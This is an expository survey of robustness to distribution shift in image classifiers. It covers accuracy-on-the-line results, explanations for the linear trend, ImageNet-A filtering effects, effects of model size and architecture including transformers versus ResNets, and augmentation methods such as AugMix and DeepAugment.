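Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models lie close to a line. The usual measure of fit is r-squared, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. Taori and colleagues report 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. For single frames from two video sets, they report 0.95 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust. They attribute the looser fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that match ImageNet's poorly and perhaps to the small number of images.

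Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. They used the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit. Much of their work used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | Shifted test set | r-squared |
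|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection process | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with software fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
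| Wildlife camera photographs | Photographs from cameras at other places | 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining, 0.536 without |

Miller and colleagues changed models' size or settings, stopped their training early or gave them as little as 1% of the training images. These changes moved models along the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, but not off it. Old and new methods fell on the same line, so decades of work on better designs had raised both accuracies together.

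The linear fit fails on some data. In Camelyon17, classifiers must detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Models with a standard accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. The fit also failed for several CIFAR-10 corruptions, most clearly Gaussian noise, and for a version of the wildlife data that split training and test images differently. Even on the standard wildlife split, the fit left nearly half of the variation unexplained, with an r-squared of 0.536. Accuracy under adversarial attack doesn't follow a line either, because ordinary training gives almost no protection at any level of standard accuracy.

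### Why a line appears

Older theory didn't predict the line because it only limits how far apart a model's two accuracies can be, based on a measure of how different the two kinds of data are. A model can fall anywhere within that limit. Two newer explanations go further.

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the observation that classifiers make similar mistakes. For each pair among 66 ImageNet models, they measured the share of images that the weaker model classified correctly and the stronger one got wrong. This share was under 9% for every pair and under 5% for about three-quarters of them. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made their mistakes independently, it would be 18%.

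If models are perfectly ordered, a stronger model correctly classifies every image that a weaker one does. Three such models might have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The 70% model gets right all the images that the 60% model does, plus another 10 in every 100, and the 80% model gets 10 more. On a new test set, each of these groups of 10 may become larger or smaller. If both change by the same proportion, the three new accuracies are still evenly spaced, so they form a straight line when plotted against standard accuracy. The line stays straight however much the share of images that all three get right changes, because that change raises or lowers all three scores equally.

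The two groups don't have to change by exactly the same proportion. Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that groups like these shrink by at most about 31% or grow by at most about 38%, apart from a small allowance. In the worst case, one group shrinks from 10% to 6.9% and the other grows from 10% to 13.8%, which puts the middle model 3.45 percentage points off the line between the other two. The allowance raises this limit to 5.5 points.

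Both conditions are necessary. Mania and Sra construct an example with a shift of the same size in which the three models make independent mistakes. Their accuracies after the shift are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, and the middle model falls 16.3 points below the line. In another example, the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is large, and the middle model is 20 points away from the line.

Mania and Sra's argument explains a rough line better than an extremely close one. Nearly all the standard models in Taori and colleagues' testbed lie within about one point of the ImageNetV2 baseline, much closer than the argument guarantees. Mania and Sra's measure of the shift also depends on the models' answers to both test sets, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a new test set will produce a line. The argument does suggest that, if the shift is moderate, a model far above the line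 must get right a fair number of images that more accurate models get wrong.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on the original data and on the shifted data, and uses the line relating these two rates to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. The method needs no labels for the shifted images, because agreement can be counted without knowing the correct answers.

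Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on geometry. Imagine each image as a point in a space with d dimensions. The points of one class scatter around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary, and its direction is a vector θ of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a distance in units of spread into a probability. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so

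probit(standard accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and move the centre by a distance β in a random direction Δ. (This β is a plain number and has nothing to do with the baseline.) The formula becomes

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(standard accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

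The argument requires θ to be chosen without knowledge of Δ, which helps explain two of the exceptions. An attacker picks the direction to suit the classifier, so the last term no longer vanishes. Pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which could lift a model above the line. The theory also implies that noise should break the pattern when it scatters the points differently from how the images vary. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving the noise they added to CIFAR-10 the same pattern of variation as the images, and r-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence for one part of the theory, but real images don't form two round clouds, and Miller and colleagues present the theory only as a starting point.

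### The bend in ImageNet-A scores

Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises nonlinearly with standard accuracy. Models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among models well above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy is associated with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

Taori and colleagues attribute the bend to the way the test set was filtered, and Mania and Sra's ordering of models helps explain why filtering would cause it. The filter removed every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Most images that a weaker model classifies correctly are ones ResNet-50 also got right, so hardly any of them remain. The additional images that a stronger model classifies correctly are ones ResNet-50 got wrong, so they stay in the test set.

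The same reasoning gives roughly the observed slope. Suppose ResNet-50 correctly classifies about 90 of every 100 ordinary images from these classes. The filter would leave the other 10. A model with 91% standard accuracy would get one of those 10 right and score 10%, and a model with 92% would score 20%. Each additional point of standard accuracy would then add 10 points on the filtered set. The agreement with the observed slope may be partly luck, because the ImageNet-A photographs came from other sources and went through further selection.

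A large gain on ImageNet-A can therefore accompany a small gain in general accuracy. To calculate effective robustness on ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Measured this way, techniques meant to increase robustness made little difference. They conclude that filtering against a model doesn't necessarily produce a test that stays hard for later models. They cite Swag, a language test made by similar filtering. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

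### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

Miller and colleagues suggest that, for shifts where the line holds, someone choosing a model for unfamiliar conditions can pick the one with the best standard accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this is unsafe as a general rule, because standard accuracy and accuracy under shift sometimes move in opposite directions.

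Their main experiment used the Camelyon17 tissue images. They took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten networks, more passes slightly raised standard accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Because the changes in standard accuracy were small, Teney and colleagues also used a method that trains 24 versions of the last layer together and penalises them for relying on the same features. These versions covered a much wider range of standard accuracy. As standard accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose, then fell.

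The likely cause is a feature that improves predictions on the original data but worsens them on the new data. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the test photographs, a classifier that relies more on the background will do better on the training photographs and worse on the test photographs. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can reduce the error on the original data while increasing it on the new data.

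Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this inverse correlation because many researchers keep only the version of each model with the highest standard accuracy. This discards versions that are less accurate on standard data but more accurate on shifted data. When Teney and colleagues pooled their ten networks and kept only the layers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical scatter with no visible downward slopes. Miller and colleagues' scatter plot for the same dataset could hide similar slopes. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets and in the published figures of several other papers.

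This is convincing evidence that the linear trend doesn't always hold, but it weakens the general rule more than the ImageNet results. Teney and colleagues place the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 among the mildest, where accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data rise together, and they say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. Some of their clearest results also come from a method designed to produce unusual classifiers. The practical danger is greatest in fields like medical imaging, where a hospital's equipment can leave a misleading trace in every image.

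Faulty training data can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data negative. They also prove a lower bound on linear classifiers' error on shifted data under these conditions. With data like this, there is no rising baseline to compare a new technique against.

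### The baseline depends on the training data

Effective robustness also assumes that the standard test is equally fair to every model. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show that this assumption fails for models with different training data. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test.

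With ImageNet as the standard test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line of the ImageNet models and so appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues made a second standard test from YFCC images, labeling them by matching captions to class names. When they used this test instead, the ImageNet models appeared more robust. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same in both comparisons.

The reversal occurs because a model does worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. This low score lowers the model's predicted score on the shifted test, which the model then exceeds. Similarly, if a student from another school does badly on one teacher's exam but as well as everyone else on a national exam, the student may not have studied that teacher's material.

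Shi and colleagues propose predicting shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests, the prediction is

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

where w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to the models. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. They tried it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. Judged by CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. Judged by both tests, they had 0.6, and the average error of the predictions fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. The apparent advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrank under the new measure.

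The original baseline can correctly show that a model does better on new photographs than expected from its ImageNet score, which is useful to someone who has only that score, but it can't show that the model's training method makes models more robust to change. The two-test baseline is better for that purpose, but researchers must train many models on each dataset and obtain a test set that matches that dataset. This is expensive and may be impossible if a company keeps its training data secret.

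### Does the subtraction hide gains that matter?

As with mCE, someone choosing a classifier usually cares most about how many mistakes it makes. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both lie within 0.3 points of the ImageNetV2 baseline, so they are about equally robust by this measure, but ResNet-152 is 23 points more accurate on those images. Taori and colleagues agree that more accurate models are useful. They want to separate gains in robustness from gains in accuracy so that researchers don't credit a special technique with an improvement that any more accurate network would have brought.

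On ImageNet-R, models rank differently by effective robustness than by accuracy. Among models without extra training data, the highest effective robustness was 22.7 points, for a network with adversarial training and a component that removes noise from its internal signals. Its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7 points. The most accurate model, at 57.8%, used a different adversarial method called AdvProp and had an effective robustness of only 7.5 points. A user would have reason to choose the AdvProp model, though a researcher might learn more from the network with the noise-removing component.

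The subtraction can also remove part of a real gain in robustness. For example, a technique might teach a network to rely more on shape, which helps it recognize both ordinary photographs and drawings. The rise in standard accuracy then raises the baseline prediction, and effective robustness counts only the accuracy on drawings above that prediction. A low score therefore shows that the improvement was no larger than models with similar standard accuracy usually achieve, but the technique may still have made the network better at handling change.

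Each percentage point of effective robustness is also harder to gain for a more accurate model. On the invented line from earlier, a model with 76% standard accuracy that lost no accuracy on the shifted images would have an effective robustness of 12.9 points. A model at 95% that also lost none would have only 5.4 points, because the line already predicts 89.6% accuracy on the shifted images. Comparing effective robustness between models with very different standard accuracies is misleading without allowing for this.

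Very small differences are also hard to interpret. The testbed includes three ResNet-50 models with ordinary training and a standard accuracy of about 76%. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges from −0.77 to −0.36 points, so a gain of a few tenths of a point may not be due to the technique being tested. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both accuracies and plot new models alongside existing ones, so readers can see the total gain and the part that standard accuracy doesn't explain.

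## Larger models and different architectures

Using a larger network was the simplest of the three proposed remedies, but the first results were discouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, while relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0%. Their figures imply that corruption, averaged over every type and severity, raised AlexNet's error by about 35 percentage points, from 43.5% to 79%, and ResNet-50's by about 37, from 23.9% to 61%. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate overall.

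This comparison says little about size, though. The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. AlexNet has about 60 million and ResNet-50 about 25 million, so the newer network is the smaller one. A fairer test compares small and large versions of one design, and the same paper has two such pairs:

| Network | Standard error | mCE | Relative mCE |
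|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Both scores improved with size in both pairs. From ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101, standard error fell by only 1.9 points but relative mCE fell by 8.5, so the larger network was more accurate on clean images and also lost less accuracy to corruption. The larger networks' predictions also changed less often under the tiny alterations in ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 43.2% for ResNeXt-101 and 52.4% for ResNeXt-50. Design matters too, since DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite being less accurate on clean images.

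ResNets show the same pattern once they are deep enough. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 69.3% for ResNet-152. Its scores on the individual corruptions imply a relative mCE of about 94%, compared with 105% for ResNet-50. They also trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers using different code, and got mCEs of 80.6%, 74.0% and 68.5%. Each rough tripling of depth lowered mCE by about six points, with little sign of levelling off. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from higher standard accuracy, because they report only mCE for these three networks.

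Small differences between networks from different sources mean little. The two ResNet-50s, trained with different code, are 3.9 points apart, which is over half the gain from tripling the depth. The ResNeXt-101 in the 2020 paper has an mCE of 66.7%, and the one in the 2019 paper has 62.2%, although their standard error rates are within half a point of each other.

### Size on renditions and filtered photographs

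Larger networks also did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The next table combines results from *The Many Faces of Robustness* and *Natural Adversarial Examples*. In the ResNeXt names, the first number in brackets is the number of parallel branches and the second is the width of each branch. Squeeze-and-excitation and CBAM are small add-on modules.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, accuracy |
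|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5 million | 76.7% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 69.3% | 58.7% | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 (32×4d) | 25 million | – | 62.3% | 4.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 88 million | 66.7% | 57.5% | 10.2% |
| ResNet-50 with squeeze-and-excitation | – | 68.2% | – | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | – | 70.0% | 63.2% | 6.9% |

ResNet-152's error on ImageNet-R was 5.2 points lower than ResNet-50's, while its error on ordinary images of the same classes was only 1.1 points lower, at 6.8% rather than 7.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues count the narrower gap between the two error rates as evidence that size improves robustness. But a network that already gets 92% of ordinary images right has little room to improve on them. On the logit scale, which allows for this, the gain is 0.22 on ImageNet-R and 0.16 on ordinary images. Most of the improvement on ImageNet-R is therefore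 about what one would expect from a generally better classifier. The improvement is still useful to anyone who needs to classify drawings, since on ImageNet-R ResNet-152 makes about one-twelfth fewer errors than ResNet-50.

The rise on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 6.1% is weaker evidence, because filtering the images against ResNet-50 exaggerates the gains of more accurate networks. Size makes almost no difference among the ResNets smaller than ResNet-50, with ResNet-18 scoring 1.15% and ResNet-34 scoring 1.87%.

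On some shifts, a larger model scores higher than a smaller one, but its score drops about as much. DeepFashion Remixed tests clothing recognition under changes in viewpoint, zoom and similar factors. It uses mean average precision, a measure for images that can have several labels. ResNet-152 beat ResNet-50 by 2.4 points on ordinary test images and by 2.0 on the shifted ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar when they retrained the last layer of various ImageNet classifiers to name 25 broad categories, such as "bird", and tested them on species and subtypes that had not been in the training data. Every network was noticeably less accurate on these subtypes, and no architecture departed much from the trend relating accuracy on them to standard accuracy.

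### Changes of design at a similar size

On ImageNet-A, some design changes helped far more than extra layers. Res2Net is a version of ResNet whose blocks combine features at several scales, so each block responds to both small details and larger parts of the image. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues report 14.59% accuracy for Res2Net-50, compared with 2.17% for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for the deeper ResNet-152. Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%. Their comparison doesn't list standard accuracy, so some of the lead may come from Res2Net being a better classifier overall, and some from the use of ResNet-50 to filter the images.

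Squeeze-and-excitation summarises the whole image in a few numbers and uses them to strengthen some of the network's features and weaken others. CBAM does the same and also weights locations in the image. Adding squeeze-and-excitation to a ResNet-50 improved its scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A by about as much as increasing its depth to 152 layers.

This equivalence did not hold on ImageNet-R. CBAM lowered ResNet-50's error by only 0.7 points, and squeeze-and-excitation raised the error of three larger networks. In the clearest case, a ResNeXt-101 (32×4d), it cut the error on ordinary images from 6.8% to 5.9% but raised the error on renditions from 58.0% to 59.6%. The module may have helped the network use cues that are reliable in photographs but misleading in drawings, although these experiments did not test that. A researcher who used only ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A would have concluded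 that the module and the extra depth improved robustness equally.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Vision transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from different image patches, seemed to offer a larger improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two DeiT models trained only on ImageNet. The small DeiT, which has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50, scored 19.0% on ImageNet-A, and the larger DeiT-base scored 28.2%.

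DeiT's training recipe also differs from the usual one for ResNets, particularly in its strong data augmentation, which includes blending pairs of training images and their labels (Mixup). Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that Mixup alone had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 4 points, so some of DeiT's lead might come from its training rather than its architecture.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to separate these effects. They criticised earlier comparisons for setting a ResNet-50 against a transformer more than three times its size, and for using different training data and augmentation. They mainly compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, the small DeiT, with 22 million parameters. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), and both reached almost the same standard accuracy.

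They then tried to improve ResNet-50 enough to close the gap by changing its optimizer (the rule for updating its parameters), learning-rate schedule and augmentation. In a longer comparison, they trained all the networks for 300 epochs with DeiT's standard recipe. Besides ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, they tested on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of paintings.

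| Network and recipe | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-C, error | Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe, 100 epochs | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe, 100 epochs | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found, 100 epochs | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S, 100 epochs | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0% | 13.0% |
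| ResNet-50, 300 epochs | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-101, 300 epochs | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8% | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S, 300 epochs | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-200, 300 epochs | 82.1% | 23.8% | 40.8% | 13.6% |
| DeiT-B, 300 epochs | 81.8% | 27.9% | 38.0% | 17.9% |

Bai and colleagues label their ImageNet-C scores mCE, but the scores look like plain average error rates. ResNet-50's score of 57.9% is close to the 61% average error implied by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, and far from their mCE of 76.7%. Scores from the two papers therefore shouldn't be compared.

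DeiT-S did better than every 100-epoch ResNet-50 on all three shifted sets. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the transformer's self-attention-like design and conclude that training choices have only subtle effects, but training had a larger effect than that in their own results. The best ResNet-50 recipe closed about a third of the original gap on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on both ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, although it lowered standard accuracy by more than a point. With DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, ResNet-50 reached 8.8% on ImageNet-A, four times what Hendrycks and colleagues had measured for it. That gain accounts for about two-fifths of DeiT's lead in their results.

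When Bai and colleagues matched networks by standard accuracy, comparing DeiT-S with a ResNet-101 twice its size, the transformer still did better by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A's images were filtered using ResNets, which could explain the small difference there. The other two sets have no such bias, so they are stronger evidence that these transformers handle altered images somewhat better than equally accurate ResNets.

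Two further experiments by Bai and colleagues support the idea that architecture affects robustness. In the first, they used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A ResNet-50 student matched the standard accuracy of its DeiT-S teacher but scored only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with the teacher's 12.2%. When they reversed the roles, the DeiT-S student scored 10.9% and the ResNet-50 teacher 4.5%. In the second experiment, they built a hybrid that fed the output of a small ResNet into a small transformer. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but scored below the pure transformer.

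These results don't show that attention itself makes DeiT more robust, because DeiT and ResNet also differ in other ways, such as how they divide up the image and which activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers) they use. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) confirmed that DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 and tested one such difference by giving ResNets depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature channel separately. The modified networks reached comparable accuracy on clean images but were still significantly less robust than DeiT.

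Bai and colleagues' results on deliberate attacks are a reason for caution about attributing robustness to an architecture as a whole. After adversarial training, DeiT-S resisted a standard attack on 40.32% of images and ResNet-50 on 32.26%. Replacing ResNet-50's activation function with the transformer's raised its figure to 40.27%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT's data augmentations also made it better than DeiT-S at resisting attacks that paste textured patches onto an image, where DeiT-S had seemed far better.

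### Why extra capacity might help

The same 300-epoch experiments provide some of the best evidence on size, because the networks share a training recipe. If the ImageNet-C scores are average error rates, corruption added about 28 percentage points to ResNet-50's error, 26 to ResNet-101's and 23 to ResNet-200's. The larger networks lost less accuracy even though they started with more. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none has been well tested.

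Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that bigger networks have more representations and more redundancy, so if damage to the image disrupts some features, others may still identify the object. As a partial check, they tested CondenseNets, which are small because their designers removed many of the connections. One had a standard error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8%, and an even sparser one had 28.9% and 84.6%. They describe these as less robust than larger models, and DenseNet-121, a larger model with a similar standard error, does have a lower mCE of 73.4%. But VGG-19 with batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals between layers, has over 140 million parameters and an mCE of 81.6% at a standard error of 25.8%, so having many parameters isn't enough. A better test would vary redundancy within one design while keeping standard accuracy fixed.

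Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a different kind of redundancy by averaging a ResNet-50's predictions over ten crops of each image, which gave it several chances at an undamaged view. This made the network more accurate, but mCE improved no more than expected from the accuracy gain. Their explanation could still be right, though, because averaging doesn't add features to a network.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" also tested two designs that process several scales at once, Multigrid networks and MSDNets. Such networks can compare fine detail with the overall picture at every layer, which the paper suggests may help them ignore noisy pixels. Both had a standard error of 24.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE, at 73.3% for the Multigrid network and 73.6% for the MSDNet. The Multigrid network was especially good on noise,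 as the explanation predicts. The MSDNet was not, although it also combines scales, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Neither design noticeably helped on ImageNet-P.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that larger models rely less on texture, since they do better on both corrupted images and renditions. They didn't test this directly by measuring shape bias in their small and large networks. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, AlexNet chose by shape about twice as often as ResNet-50 did, so a network can rely more on shape and still classify badly. The closest test is Bai and colleagues' result on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images are repainted so that texture no longer indicates the class. Accuracy rose from 9.5% for ResNet-50 to 13.6% for ResNet-200, the largest ResNet tested. This fits the hypothesis, but standard accuracy also rose by 4 points, and ResNet-200 still got most of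 the images wrong.

### Model families since 2025

Newer vision models make it harder to isolate the effect of size. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The largest is a transformer with 7 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as the largest ResNeXt above. The smaller versions have 21 million to 800 million parameters.

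DINOv3 trained a 7-billion-parameter model first, then distilled it into the smaller versions. A comparison across the family therefore measures how much of the large model's ability a smaller network can keep, rather than what a small network would learn by itself. If a small DINOv3 model did nearly as well as the large one on renditions, that would mean only that the finished classifier didn't need the extra size, which might still have been essential for the original training. The outcome could also depend on the student's architecture, given how little a ResNet-50 learned from DeiT-S about handling shifted images.

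A comparison of model sizes also has to fix the image resolution, because accuracy can change with resolution while the number of parameters stays the same. The DINOv3 researchers trained the large model mostly on images 256 pixels wide, then briefly on crops of 512 and 768 pixels. The extra training slightly improved its accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, it tended to reduce accuracy at lower resolutions and increase it at higher ones.

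Larger versions don't always do better on images that differ greatly from everyday photographs. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested the family on medical images and found that neither larger models nor higher resolutions consistently improved the results. In one experiment, which used tissue slides from Camelyon16 for training and Camelyon17 for testing, the 21-million-parameter model beat the 86-million-parameter one on several measures. A hospital that chose the larger model based on its results on ordinary photographs could get worse results on its own slides.

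## Data augmentation methods and what each improved

The most direct way to prepare a classifier for damaged images is to train it on the damage it will face. Early experiments, including the blur experiment mentioned earlier, suggested that this gives little protection against other kinds of damage. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2018 finding by Geirhos and others that networks tended to memorise the particular distortion they had trained on.

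Training on many corruptions at once works much better. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on all the corruptions but one, then testing it on the one left out. Over the 13 corruptions they could test this way, accuracy averaged about 92%, compared with 76% for ordinary training. The 92% probably overstates how well such a network would handle a new kind of corruption, since some of the corruptions are similar. For instance, the network tested on Gaussian blur had been trained on defocus blur. But the result suggests that variety prevents some of the memorising, and most of the methods below are meant to add variety without using the test corruptions.

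### Noise

Adding random noise to the training images destroys fine detail, so the network has to learn from coarser features. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) tested speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by 1 + x, where x is a random number from a normal distribution. Training with this noise lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 68.3%.

Over 70% of that improvement in mCE was on other kinds of noise. The average corruption error fell from 82% to 51% on the three noise corruptions, but by only 3 points on the other twelve corruptions.

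Other versions are more elaborate. Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square, which leaves the rest of the image sharp. ANT, from Rusak and colleagues, learns a noise distribution that causes the classifier to make errors and trains the classifier on that noise.

### Stylized ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs to make a network rely on shape. The repainted copies also serve as augmentation when the network trains on them together with the ordinary photographs.

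Training on photographs repainted in the style of paintings improves accuracy on both corrupted images and renditions, but makes the network slightly worse on ordinary photographs. The strength of the repainting matters a little. The AugMix paper reported a mean corruption error (mCE) 0.6 points lower when the repainting gave equal weight to the photograph's content and the painting's style than when it aimed only for the style.

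### AugMix

AugMix builds varied images out of simple operations such as rotating, shifting, posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels) and solarizing (inverting the bright pixels). For each training image x, the program does the following:

1. It picks between one and three operations at random, each with a random strength, and applies them to x one after another. This is a chain. It makes three chains, which give three altered copies of x.
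2. It draws three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and averages the copies pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original image.
4. It repeats all this to get a second altered image.

In symbols, the altered image is

x_augmix = m × x + (1 − m) × [ w₁ × chain₁(x) + w₂ × chain₂(x) + w₃ × chain₃(x) ]

The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution and m from a Beta distribution, both uniform by default. A long chain of operations soon makes an image unrecognisable, so the method averages several short chains and mixes the original back in. This produces varied images that stay fairly close to the original.

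AugMix also changes what the network learns from these images. Let p be the network's predicted probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ its predictions for the two altered ones, and y the correct label. Training minimises

loss = L(p, y) + λ × JS(p; p₁; p₂)

L is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets the importance of the second term, the consistency loss. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions differ from their average M = (p + p₁ + p₂) / 3:

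JS(p; p₁; p₂) = [ KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ] / 3

Here KL(p‖M) is the sum over all classes of p × ln(p / M). Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two classes and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.7 and 0.5 on the altered ones. The average probability is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and JS, the average of those terms, is 0.068. If the network gave the same probabilities for all three images, JS would be zero. The term therefore pushes the network to give the same probabilities for the original and altered images.

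Hendrycks and colleagues measured each part's contribution on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 26.9%. Applying a single random chain of augmentations to each image, without mixing, lowered this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it further to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. The single random chain alone thus achieved well over half of the full method's gain on these small images.

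On ImageNet, random chains alone lowered mean corruption error from 80.6% to 76.1%, while full AugMix lowered it to 68.4%. AugMix also made predictions steadier on ImageNet-P, where each frame differs slightly from the last. It cut the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%, while Stylized ImageNet cut it only to 55.0%.

### DeepAugment

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced together with ImageNet-R, makes stranger images by sabotaging a neural network. It uses image-to-image networks, which take in a picture and put out a picture. One, EDSR, normally sharpens low-resolution images. The other, CAE, normally compresses and reconstructs them. The procedure is:

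1. Load the network and distort its weights with a random selection of changes, such as setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them.
2. Pass a clean training image through the network, and distort the activations (the signals between layers) on the way, for instance by flipping them or reversing the signs of a random part.
3. Save the picture that comes out, with the original label. Now and then, draw a new set of weight distortions.
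4. Once both networks have processed the whole training set, train the classifier on the clean images together with the two distorted copies.

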